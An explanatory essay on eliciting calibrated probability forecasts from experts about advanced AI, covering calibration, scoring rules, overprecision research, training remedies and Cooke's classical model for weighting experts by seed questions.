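# Eliciting calibrated probability distributions from experts about advanced AI

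## What a calibrated distribution is and how one is elicited

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting probability distributions from specialists when data are missing. Risk analysts have used it for flood barriers, volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). A typical request is for an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the year in which AI can do a particular task, such as running a company's accounts for a year without human help.

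A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. Suppose that in 2026 an expert gives 2028, 2034 and 2058 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the arrival of X. The expert then sees a 5% chance that X arrives by 2028, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034, and a 95% chance that it arrives by 2058. The remaining 5% covers later dates and the possibility that X never arrives. The years 2028 to 2058 are the expert's 90% interval. If the expert is calibrated, about nine in ten such intervals should contain the truth.

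An analyst turns the three points into a distribution by plotting them on a graph, with years along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, and drawing a rising curve through them. Many curves fit, and they can give different probabilities for years the expert wasn't asked about. Joining the points with straight lines gives a 65% chance that X arrives by 2042, while a lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell shape, gives 79%. Software usually chooses the curve by trying several standard families and keeping the one that fits best.

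Practitioners also disagree about which quantiles to ask for. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan doubts that people can judge the outer ones. For *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), he asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow, a 33-minute trip in usual traffic. He first asked some for an upper limit they were 95% confident of and others for one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes, as if the two phrases meant the same thing. This was only one small sample, but the result is part of his case for asking for the median (the 50% quantile) and the quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts.

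The order of the questions matters too. O'Hagan asked about 180 people, over ten courses, for the probabilities that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims at the 2011 census and that they had more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a number already in mind pulls later answers towards it. Effects of this kind are the main reason for having a procedure, since an expert who is simply asked for a number may give one that reflects how the question was asked.

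### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) illustrates this with weather forecasts. Of all the days on which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% in the long run. Likewise, three quarters of a long series of 75% intervals should contain the true value.

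An expert's intervals can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose three people give 90% intervals for the years in which ten inventions first went on sale. Ann answers "between 1000 and 2026" nine times and "between 1000 and 1001" once. Nine of her intervals contain the truth, as they should, but nobody learns anything from them. Ben's intervals are two years wide and look useful, but only four contain the truth, so anyone who relied on his stated 90% would be misled. Cora's intervals are about fifteen years wide, and nine contain the truth. Hers are the best for planning because they are calibrated and also informative, meaning that the probability is concentrated in a fairly small range.

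Statisticians often call informativeness "sharpness". Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, advise choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, while measuring calibration also requires the outcomes. To show how easily flawed forecasts can pass a check on calibration, they simulated 10,000 occasions with four forecasters. One knew the current state of the atmosphere perfectly. Another ignored it and issued the long-run average distribution every time, with 90% intervals about 40% wider than necessary. The other two had built-in biases. They then checked where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution (at its 10% point, its 60% point and so on). For a calibrated forecaster these positions should be spread evenly, and they were almost evenly spread for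 all four.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that rates a stated probability or distribution against the outcome. The best known comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which proposed squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is their average.

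The Brier score is proper, meaning it rewards honest reporting. A forecaster who privately believes an event is 70% likely gets an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by reporting 70%. This is the lowest, and therefore best, expected score available to them. Claiming certainty gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25. Brier wanted this property because forecasters under earlier systems had learnt to hedge to improve their scores.

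Brier's own example also shows that the score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It covers ten forecasts of rain, and rain fell three times. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those of the version in common use today. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored better because they distinguished wet days from dry ones. A whole curve over years can be scored the same way, since it implies a probability for "by 2030", another for "by 2031" and so on.

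### Why one event settles so little

Suppose an expert's 5% quantile for the arrival of X is 2028, and X arrives in 2027. The expert could still be well calibrated, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. If X had arrived in 2040, well inside the expert's interval, that wouldn't have shown good calibration either, since a careless guesser with an equally wide interval would have looked just as good.

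Calibration becomes easier to judge quickly as the number of questions grows. A calibrated expert who gives 90% intervals for ten unrelated questions will catch nine or ten of the answers about 74% of the time, and seven or fewer about 7% of the time, so seven hits are a mild warning. A calibrated forecaster would do as badly as Ben, who caught four, only about once in 7,000 attempts. With a single question, a miss should raise only some suspicion. One outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

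The pool can mix unprecedented events with ordinary ones because, as Dawid stressed, calibration, unlike the textbook notion of frequency, does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. But calibration over such a pool describes the forecaster. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, drew the strict conclusion that calibration belongs to a person's entire body of opinion, and that long-run frequencies have no bearing on the probability of any particular event. Many practitioners are more hopeful and ask their experts seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, then treat the results as a guide to how well the same experts will judge the question that matters.

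Someone other than the expert has to do this checking. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Even if 80% of outcomes kept landing above their medians, the forecaster would have no reason, under their own distribution, to change how they forecast. Dawid considered this result an embarrassment for the theory of rational belief. For elicitation, it means that an expert's confidence in being calibrated is no evidence that they are.

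### Four kinds of question about AI

How much checking is possible depends on the question, and questions about AI differ enormously in this respect.

Some questions resolve within months, meaning that someone observes and records the answer. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists had to predict the longest tasks any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of that year. A few dozen questions like this would be enough to expose someone like Ben.

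Other questions are just as clear but can take decades to resolve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. They reported the years when the combined forecast reached 10% and 50%, and the 50% year was 2047. An answer may come sooner, but anyone who must decide now has to use the forecast before its quality is known.

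Some questions stay in dispute because their terms are vague, and the standard example is "When will we have artificial general intelligence?" Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement* distinguishes uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which only agreement about words can remove. Two experts who name different years for general intelligence may hold identical views about how the technology will develop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff revised, concludes that definitions explain part of the disagreement about dates, but that much of it remains even among people who share a definition and the same data. The usual remedy is to write down in advance what would count, as the forecasting platform Metaculus does for "weak" and "strong" general intelligence.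 *Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) gives the general rule of asking for quantities that someone could at least potentially observe. But the more precise question may no longer be the one the policymaker cared about.

The last kind of question can never be checked. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents also had to give a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reproduces the wording. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and because the question has no end date, a "no" can never be confirmed. Questions about what would have happened otherwise can't be checked either, because they depend on a world nobody can observe. For example, measuring how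 much AI has added to online fraud requires knowing how much fraud there would be without AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) identify this missing baseline as a difficulty even where AI only worsens a familiar risk.

Experts can sometimes judge a quantity that nobody can observe. Goossens and Cooke consider a chemical's toxicity to humans a suitable question for experts, even though nobody deliberately measures it, because measurements on other species bear on it. They require that related experiments exist, so that one can test the experts on similar questions. They exclude the existence of God because it has no experts in this sense. Much of the disagreement over the probability of human extinction from AI is about whether that question is more like a chemical's toxicity to humans or more like the existence of God.

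### The procedures and where they came from

Six kinds of procedure recur in the literature. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many specialists and summarise their separate answers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts describes in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Delphi keeps the experts anonymous and shows them a summary of everyone's answers before they revise their own. IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a two-round variant of Delphi with a guided discussion between rounds. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a small group of experts to agree on one distribution. The classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, keeps the experts apart and weights them by their performance on seed questions. In a forecasting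 tournament, many people forecast the same list of questions and the organisers score them as the answers become known.

O'Hagan thinks it is impossible to say which formal protocol is best, because nobody has randomly assigned enough real experts to the different protocols on enough questions. The protocols also take a lot of work. Goossens and Cooke report that past studies used four to twenty experts and took between one month and one year of working time.

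The idea of collecting expert opinion systematically dates from the 1950s, when RAND developed the Delphi method. Early Delphi studies asked for single best guesses, which, as Simola and colleagues note, give no indication of uncertainty. The use of probabilities began with studies of nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). No reactor had yet suffered the kind of meltdown being studied. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into the smaller failures that would have to combine to produce it, and relied on expert judgment where they had no failure data. Goossens and Cooke call their 1975 study the first to use expert judgment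 extensively.

The study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. About two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. A small coolant leak and operator errors caused it, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk. The accident restored the method's reputation by supporting the team's list of routes to a meltdown, though a single accident provided little evidence about whether their probabilities were right.

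The lasting change was in procedure. Goossens and Cooke date the first attempt at a structured process for a whole elicitation to NUREG-1150, an NRC study of 1990. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes how one large nuclear-safety project made such a change. The project first relied mainly on its own staff and in-house experts, and reviewers strongly criticised the results. The organisers then trained the experts in judging probabilities, helped them split hard judgments into parts, interviewed them one at a time and documented the results. About 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories supplied roughly 1,000 distributions, and the reviewers were much more satisfied. Reviewers can judge whether a process is careful, but their approval does not show that the distributions were calibrated.

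AI policymakers are now in a position similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's in 1972. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, but there is hardly any historical data on those risks. Touzet and colleagues recommend filling the gap with structured elicitation from calibrated experts. In one arrangement they sketch, developers would produce the risk estimates and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. They argue that numbers make it easier to rank dangers and to see where a safeguard would help most, but warn that people tend to trust a figure because it looks precise.

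Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war they think unlikely, and to avoid building policy around a point estimate. One of their reasons is that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to measure how well calibrated its forecasters are.

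## Experiments on intervals that are too narrow

Few forecasts about AI have resolved, but psychologists can measure calibration quickly by asking about quantities with known values, such as the length of the Nile or the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Participants usually give a 90% interval for each quantity, and the experimenters calculate the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the answer. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that the hit rate is usually between 30% and 60%.

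Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this error overprecision and distinguish it from two others also called overconfidence. Suppose Dana gets 12 out of 20 on a quiz, which is the class average. If she thinks she got 15, she is overestimating her score. If she thinks she beat most of the class, she is ranking herself too high. Overprecision is being too sure of one's guesses. If Dana's guesses at her scores are right on average but her 90% ranges contain the score only half the time, she is overprecise even though she doesn't overrate herself.

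*Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, since someone with a nearly perfect score has little room to guess too high. Overprecision matters most for elicitation, because the questions are about the world and not the expert's own merits.

### How large the error is

The classic study is Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1969 draft that circulated for years before it was published. The subjects were mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. Each gave quartiles for a series of unknown quantities, plus one very low and one very high value. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), reports the results. When students gave their 1% and 99% quantiles,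 46% of the true values fell outside them, where 2% should have. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% fell outside. A third group gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and 47% fell outside.

The quartiles were also too close together, but by a smaller factor. In two later groups, 33% of the true values fell between the quartiles instead of the expected 50%, and 39% fell outside the 1% and 99% quantiles instead of the expected 2%. If the errors follow a bell curve, these students should have made their quartile ranges about 1.6 times as wide and their 98% ranges about 2.7 times as wide. This supports O'Hagan's advice to ask for quartiles and let a fitted curve supply the outer quantiles. But when Alpert and Raiffa tried that with a few students on questions about proportions, it did not reduce the number of misses.

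Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found the same overprecision with general-knowledge questions like the balloon question. They also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were. So a person can be fairly well calibrated on yes-or-no questions and still give intervals that are far too narrow.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) tested professionals on a question that matters to them, which avoids the objection that nobody cares about the answers to general-knowledge questions. In 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high value that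 it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which together make an 80% interval. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the interval 36% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts implies. All the executives in each survey were predicting the same return, so the forecasts cover only about ten separate years, and those years included a financial crisis. None of the 280 who answered in the first quarter of 2008 gave an interval that included the crash that followed. The response rate was also only 5% to 8%. The width of the intervals is better evidence because it does not depend on how any one year turned out. The intervals averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval that wide, although anyone could look up the past returns.

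Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the series to 2017. The hit rate for the new years was 24%, even lower than before. The executives' average forecast, about 5%, matched the average return over the whole period, so they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the market. Their only error was that their intervals were too narrow.

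### Whether experts do better

McKenzie and colleagues compared experts with novices by giving 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology workers. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design removes the effect of other differences between the groups, such as age. The researchers told everyone to expect about four misses in the 40 intervals.

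On questions whose answer was a percentage, the experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experts did know more, and their intervals were narrower and centred closer to the truth. But these two differences cancelled out, because a better centre raises the hit rate and a narrower interval lowers it.

The other questions asked for quantities, such as IBM's revenue. The centres of the experts' intervals were again closer to the true values, but this time the intervals were no narrower than the novices'. They contained the true value 43% of the time, against 36% for the novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to give wide enough ranges for the industry's huge numbers, which averaged 27 billion. The experts' hit rate was still less than half their stated confidence.

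McKenzie and colleagues then described the experiment to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results for the percentage questions. These students expected the experts' intervals to contain the true value 75% of the time. They correctly predicted that the experts' intervals would be narrower and centred closer to the true values. An organiser who recruits specialists can therefore expect more accurate best guesses and more informative distributions, but has little reason to expect better calibration.

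Some professionals have done much better. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two studies in which weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature. The ranges should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. Forecasters like these make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the result the next, which might explain their skill. But practice alone is not enough. In another study, 28 people forecast the weather up to five days ahead, and 30% of the outcomes fell in the outer 2% of their distributions.

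### Why people give narrow intervals

One explanation is anchoring. A person starts with a best guess, moves outwards to find a low and a high value, and stops too soon. If so, writing down a best guess first should make the range narrower. Test results conflict. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues report that a 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg found narrower ranges after a first guess. Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) found wider ones. One suggestion is that experts and novices react differently to being asked for a first guess.

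Another explanation is that people judge from too few examples. Suppose someone thinks of a few comparable cases and uses the lowest and highest as the range. If *n* cases are drawn at random, the chance that a new one falls inside their range is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). For three cases that is 50%, which is close to the hit rates in the experiments, and a 90% range would take 19 cases. If people use few cases because they can only hold a few in mind at once, this would also explain why experts' hit rates are no higher than novices'.

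But people give narrow ranges even when the examples are in front of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Brown in which 31 people estimated 14 quantities with extensive historical data beside each question, such as eight years of quarterly figures for the consumer price index. 42% of the true values fell outside the range between their 1% and 99% quantiles. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had copied the lowest and highest past values. The finance executives ignored the historical spread of returns in much the same way.

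A third explanation is that people prefer to give informative estimates. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, treat an estimate as something one person tells another, who has to use it. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would probably think "$480,000 to $520,000" a better estimate than "$200,000 to $800,000", although only the wider range contains the price. The blog post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* defends narrow intervals on this basis, arguing that in ordinary conversation it makes sense to give up some accuracy for a more useful answer. A reader objected that this explains why people give rough 50% ranges in daily life, but not why they fail to widen them when a researcher specifically asks for 90%.

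If people were knowingly trading accuracy for usefulness, they would know that their "90%" intervals often miss. McKenzie and colleagues report that people are partly aware of this. When asked afterwards how many of their intervals contained the answer, participants usually give an estimate between the level requested and the true hit rate. A desire to be helpful may therefore explain part of the gap between those two, while the rest is a real misjudgment. Two other results suggest that the misjudgment is large. Alpert and Raiffa's students missed 47% of the time even when asked for the lowest and highest *possible* values, which gave them little reason to answer narrowly. In an experiment by Pickhardt and Wallace, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, offering course credit made no difference to the number of misses.

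No one explanation covers all of these results, and Boutros and colleagues think a single cause is unlikely. Organisers therefore have to choose remedies by how well they have worked.

### Changing the question

The simplest remedy is to replace the single 80% interval with two separate questions, asking the expert for a value they are 90% sure is too low and another they are 90% sure is too high. The two requests are logically equivalent, but *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) notes that Soll and Klayman found people less overconfident with the second. A blog post by Matthew Mandelkern and his co-author cites one such comparison, in which single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and ranges built from separate ends did so 57% of the time, closing nearly half of the gap to 80%.

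Many organisers also ask for the low and high values before the best guess, so that the guess can't act as an anchor. The evidence for this is weaker. Tests of anchoring conflict, and Lichtenstein and colleagues report a 1975 study by Selvidge in which people did better when they started from the middle. When people gave the quartiles and median first, 8% of the true answers fell outside their 1% and 99% quantiles, compared with 16% when they gave the outer quantiles first.

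Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess. They then added a step in which the experts said how confident they were that the interval contained the truth, instead of aiming for an assigned confidence level. An analyst can then rescale every interval to a common level. Suppose an expert gives 20 to 40, with a best guess of 30 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 17 to 43. According to the abstract, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, 68.1% of the 80% intervals contained the truth, which leaves 11.9 percentage points of overconfidence (margin of error 3.5 to 20.3).

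This is much better than the 39% or 57% above, but those figures come from different people and questions, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much of the improvement came from the fourth step. The rescaling also assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the interval's width, which fails near certainty. Under that rule, an expert who is 50% confident in an interval would be 100% confident in one twice as wide.

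A more thorough change is to stop asking for intervals. In Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), a method that Haran, Moore and Morewedge published in 2010, the organiser divides the whole range of possible answers into bins, the expert says how likely each bin is to contain the truth, and the organiser calculates an interval from those probabilities. Haran reports in a dissertation that SPIES reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. One likely reason is that the expert has to consider values far from the best guess before dismissing them.

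The effect was large in an older experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, as reported by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Some people gave quantiles, while others judged fixed values, estimating for example how likely it was that Canada's population exceeded 25 million. In the first group, 34% of true values fell outside the range between the 1% and 99% quantiles, compared with 5% outside the equivalent range in the second. Each group had only seven to nine people, though. In another small study, weather forecasters did better when they chose the values themselves, and the poorly calibrated weather forecasts described above came from a task with fixed categories.

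Participants can also infer roughly where the answer lies from the choice of bins, such as a list of populations from 5 to 50 million. In an experiment, the organisers know the answer and can place the bins sensibly around it. But nobody knows in which year AI will be able to run a company's accounts unaided, so the organisers can't be sure whether the last bin should begin in 2040 or 2140, and experts may take their choice as a hint.

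### Training people

Alpert and Raiffa also tried training. After students had answered ten questions, they showed them how often their intervals had missed the true value, explained the results and urged them to set their extreme values further apart. The students then answered ten more questions. Schaefer and Borcherding gave 22 students four sessions with feedback after each, and Pickhardt and Wallace ran two groups for five and six sessions. The table gives the share of true values outside the 1% and 99% quantiles, using figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected. A calibrated person would have 2%.

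| Training | Before, or first session | After, or last session |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, business students | 39% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, students from other departments | 21% | 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 39% | 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 32% | 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 46% | 24% |

Every group improved, but the true values still fell outside their intervals several times too often. Telling people to check their own answers can make their intervals even narrower. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure their quartiles enclosed half of the probability. Most of the students who adjusted their answers narrowed the range, and 47% of the true values fell outside their outer quantiles.

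Calibration training may not carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that trainees improved modestly on several related tasks but not at all on two others. About a third of the subjects seemed to need no training on some tasks. Transfer matters for AI because experts have to be trained on questions with known answers and then asked questions whose answers are unknown.

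People learn even less from ordinary experience. Boutros and colleagues followed executives who forecast the market repeatedly and could see each result. After a miss, executives widened their next interval by about 2 points on average, when it needed to be almost 30 points wider. They widened it by 3 points after the first miss and not at all by the ninth. The executives who were worst calibrated at the start adjusted the least. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people revise their beliefs correctly but start out much too sure of them, so a person who is certain that markets are calm treats a crash as a freak event.

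The most encouraging evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events over several years from 2011. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Among those who received training and worked in teams, the gap was about 1 point.

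The tournament made good calibration easier than the interval experiments did. The organisers mostly asked for the probability of a stated event, such as Italy defaulting on its debt by the end of 2011, and people are less overconfident in that format. Most questions closed within a year, some within weeks, and forecasters could revise their answers as news came in. The results show that motivated people can be well calibrated about near events, but not that they would give wide enough intervals for a date decades away.

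### Learning from an overcautious AI

People learn calibration poorly from feedback on right and wrong answers, and personal coaching is expensive. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a cheaper method. Researchers asked 300 novices to judge the probability that cells in pictures were blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. The participants first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. They then practised with an AI system, seeing its prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged 120 new cells without help, for a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

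All the participants saw predictions from the same system, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its verdicts without probabilities. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100% because the system was so accurate. The third saw the system's original probabilities, which were much too cautious because its makers had trained it on people's judgments.

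Only the third group became better calibrated. The average squared gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the gap for the other groups hardly changed. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, from around 70%, so the third group's advantage did not come from recognising blasts better. Its members had learnt to give less extreme probabilities. Almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90% before they saw the AI's predictions, compared with fewer than 40% afterwards.

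This is probably because the novices were right far less often than the system. Someone who is right 70% of the time and copies the confidence of a system that is right 94% of the time will be overconfident. The cautious display happened to suit the novices better. But they may have learnt only to give less extreme answers, which would worsen the calibration of anyone who was already too cautious. They also took the test on the same sort of picture they had practised with, so the experiment does not show that they would be better calibrated about anything else.

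### What known answers cannot show

The hit rate in all these experiments depends partly on which questions were chosen. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short list may happen to contain many questions that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and that even a sensible person will look overconfident on such a list. The executives' forecasts avoid this problem, since nobody chose the stock market's returns to be surprising, and they still show large overprecision. The forecasts about AI that have resolved offer another check, and many of them were also too narrow.

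The evidence from these experiments is mixed on whether people become more overprecise as they look further ahead. In Pickhardt and Wallace's simulated factory, 7% of outcomes fell outside players' 98% ranges for events one day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three. This suggests that forecasts over decades would be far worse. But when Ben-David and colleagues asked executives to forecast the average market return over ten years, they were less overprecise than for the next year's return. A ten-year average varies less than a single year's return, so the two questions are not equally hard, and neither resembles a forecast of an invention that doesn't exist yet.

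If overprecision were constant, an organiser could correct for it by testing each expert on questions with known answers and stretching their other intervals to match. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw several difficulties with this method. An expert who suspects that their intervals will be stretched may narrow them in advance. The corrected probabilities of all possible outcomes may no longer add up to 100%. Most importantly, the test questions have to be as hard as the real ones, and the organiser can only guess how hard it is to predict when a new technology will arrive.

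## Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

An organiser can weight experts using Cooke's classical model, which leaves their intervals unchanged. The analyst scores each expert's answers to the seed questions and gives better scorers more weight in an average of everyone's distributions. The model is called "classical" by analogy with classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it with the seed questions.

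### Scoring the quantiles

An expert usually gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% above the highest. The analyst counts how many seed answers fell into each bin and measures how far the results differ from these percentages.

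Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. Call the expected share of a bin *p* and the observed share *s*. With *N* seed questions, the mismatch is

2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The mismatch is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing. If the expert's quantiles are right, the mismatch arises only by luck and roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability, under this distribution, that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A score near 1 means the results fit the expert's claims well, and a score near 0 means the mismatch is very hard to explain by bad luck.

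Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across expert A's bins, so the observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four contributions sum to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 with probability 0.83, so A's statistical accuracy is 0.83.

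For Expert B, the four bins contain 4, 1, 2 and 3 of the true answers, so seven of the ten lie outside B's 90% intervals. The bins contribute 0.832, −0.150, −0.162 and 0.538, which sum to 1.057. This gives a mismatch of 21.1 and a statistical accuracy of about 0.0001.

The same formula gives these scores for other results on ten questions:

| True answers in each bin | Outside the 90% interval | Statistical accuracy |
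|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Expert A) | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 (Expert B) | 7 | 0.0001 |

With ten questions, two misses score better than none. Each outer bin should hold half an answer, which is impossible, and one answer in each scores higher than zero. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, and a score of 1 requires at least twenty.

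Small differences in the calibration score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers differed only in four medians. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, because the second expert's four medians equalled the true values and the scoring rule counts such answers in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated, and advise treating the score as a rough indication that matters mainly when it is very low.

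### Adding informativeness and forming the weights

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide intervals, so the model also scores informativeness. The analyst first sets a range for each question, from the lowest to the highest number any expert gave, extended to include the true answer if it lies outside, plus a 10% margin at each end. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that range. For each of the four bins, the analyst divides the probability the expert put there (0.05 or 0.45) by the bin's share of the range, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by that probability. The sum is the expert's score for that question, and the analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

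For a percentage that could be anything from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give an information score of 0.55. Halving the distances from 50, to 40, 50 and 60, raises the score to about 1.15, and each further halving adds roughly another 0.6. A wide interval can also score well. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 give 1.15, because nearly half of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

Each expert's weight is their statistical accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a cut-off. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one.

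Suppose Expert A's information score is 1 and Expert B's is 2, so B's intervals are about a third as wide. A's unscaled weight is 0.83 and B's is 0.0002, so B supplies about one part in 4,000 of the combined distribution. Narrower intervals would hardly help B. Hanea and Nane report information scores for 322 experts in early studies, ranging from 0.25 to 3.81. If A had the lowest of these scores and B the highest, A would still get 550 times as much weight as B. To match A's weight, B would then have to halve the width of every interval more than 3,000 times.

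This is because accuracy can change by a factor of thousands when a few answers fall in the wrong place, while information changes slowly. Cooke calls accuracy a "fast" function and information a "slow" one, and wants accuracy to dominate (*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, 2016). But the weighting protects less against milder overprecision. The expert in the table who missed four answers in ten has an accuracy of 0.10. If that expert had an information score of 3 and A had a score of 0.5, the expert would get 42% of the weight in a panel with A.

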